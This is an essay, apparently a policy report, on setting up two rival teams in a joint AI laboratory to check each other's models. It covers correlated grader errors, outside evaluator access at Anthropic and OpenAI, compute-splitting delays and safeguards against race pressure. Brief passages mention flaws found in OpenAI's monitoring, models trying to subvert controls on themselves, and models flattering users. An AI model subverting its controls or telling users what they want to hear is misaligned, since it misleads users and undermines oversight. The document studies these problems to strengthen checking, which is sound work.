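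More graders do not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so a laboratory could learn more by investigating disagreements than by counting votes.

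How independent two models are also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This is partly because every forecaster misses surprising events, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 on those questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, models from the same two families had a correlation of only 0.12, while several other models averaged 0.90.

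Using models from different companies is therefore poor evidence of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base models, and use the same tests. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared just as many errors. A second checker helped most where its errors differed most from those of the model it replaced, although the study compared only six combinations. These studies cover ordinary questions, not searches for dangerous behaviour, so a laboratory would have to measure the overlap in errors on its own tests.

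### What outside checks have involved

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to acting as rival evaluators. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the findings in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported that every model from both companies, except o3, tended to some degree to tell users what they wanted to hear.

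The exercise showed that competitors could examine each other's models without merging. But the models were already on sale, and neither company saw how the other had trained them. Each had also developed its models with its own tests in mind, so those tests may have favoured its own models.

METR has looked further inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and expected the company to revise its public report afterwards.

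On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators lasting "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms for the team's six members, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that other evaluators receive less access.

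OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for models trying to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

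| | METR at Anthropic | Outside evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each organisation |
| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it has not approved |
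| Withheld | Customer data, legal advice and, by default, model architecture | Internal messages, according to a critic |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the scheme did not meet Altman's pledge.

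Even limited access can expose faults. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer and found several weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They also could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from their public summary.

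In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected in September that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. Under the terms announced in October, METR can publish without Anthropic's consent, which answers part of the objection, but it still cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run. METR also works inside both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both assessments.

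### What dividing the computing power would cost

Evaluating a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so splitting a joint laboratory's computing power matters most when both teams build models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in September 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fivefold a year. If the laboratory's supply grows at that rate, a team with a fraction f of it must wait 12 × ln(1/f)/ln 5 months to match a training run that uses the whole supply today. For an equal split, f is one half and the delay is about five months.

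| Division between the teams | Delay in months at fivefold growth | Delay in months at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 5 and 5 | 8 and 8 |
| 75% and 25% | 2 and 10 | 3 and 15 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 and 17 | 1 and 25 |

With a 75–25 split, the second team has a third as much computing power as the first. The first team loses only two months, but the second is eight months behind it and may lack the experience to judge the first team's newest model. An equal split slows the first team more but gives the laboratory two teams with comparable models. It also need not cancel the benefit of pooling resources. In Forethought's 2026 plan, training runs would be three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so runs half that size would still be 1.5 or five times as large.

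These delays describe computing power, not the models' abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a measure called effective compute, which also counts efficiency improvements. A second team might find such improvements and shorten the delay for both. Laboratories also use chips for small experiments. Two teams could divide these experiments between them, or waste chips by duplicating them. The teams could instead take turns with all the chips, like detectors at a linear collider. Each could then train a full-sized model, but only half as often.

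A five-month delay would matter less if the laboratory had no serious outside competitor. Forethought argues that a larger lead over China would let an American project slow down at a dangerous moment, and the delay would reduce that lead.

### Race pressure and secrets

The teams might also rush to beat each other and do worse work, as the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied did, and an AI team could lose more than credit for a paper. If the laboratory gave the next large training run to whichever team was ahead, a team that reported a fault in its own model could lose time and computing power. The laboratory could reduce this pressure by fixing each team's share of computing power in advance.

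Security is harder to reconcile with checking. Forethought notes that the risk of theft grows with the number of people, buildings and projects. A team checking its rival's model may need to see that model's weights, training data and code. According to CNA, AI companies already worry that outside evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Clubic reports that this is why Anthropic normally withholds its model architecture from METR. A rival team, which builds models itself, could use such secrets more directly. If it copied the other team's methods, the two models would also become more alike, which would weaken the check.

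A laboratory could limit both problems by giving each team a small group of evaluators who do not build models and who work on the rival's premises, using its equipment. METR's team at Anthropic already works apart even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and the researchers in the OpenAI pilot used devices that never left the building. These rules protect secrets, but they also prevent evaluators from asking their own team's builders for help with what they find.

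### Conditions for a useful pair

Keeping the teams apart would not be enough, because Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the designs to avoid them. A joint laboratory could require one team to test a model's behaviour and the other to study its internal workings, and could choose AI graders whose errors overlap least.

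The teams should also write separate definitions of what a model must not do, because neither will test for a danger that a shared definition leaves out. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier software project in which researchers wrote two independent specifications and compared them mathematically. The comparison revealed faults before anyone wrote the programs. In another experiment, one person wrote all the specifications, so they differed only in the language used.

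Individuals need a safe way to disagree with their own team. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel that must resolve safety complaints, not just record them, and in which a representative speaks for the complainant to preserve anonymity. She also recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. These safeguards would matter even more in a laboratory with a monopoly, because a researcher who lost a job there might be unable to do similar work elsewhere.

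Both teams should get credit when a model passes their checks, as ATLAS and CMS did for the Higgs, and a team that finds a serious fault in its rival's model should gain as much as one that improves its own. The laboratory should reward only reports of faults that others can reproduce, or the teams might compete to file trivial complaints.

For planned assessments, both teams should fix their tests in advance and submit their reports at the same time, without seeing each other's first. Either team should report signs of immediate danger without waiting for the joint date. Hastings-Woodhouse wants reports at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the American president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time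 such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Finally, one authority must be able to stop both teams. The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have binding legal powers, and she wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to trigger an emergency pause. In an international laboratory, the member states would have to grant those powers by treaty. A pause should cover both teams until the board understands the problem, since otherwise a team that reported a danger would fall behind its rival. The board's members should have no stake in an early release, because they could pressure both teams at once.
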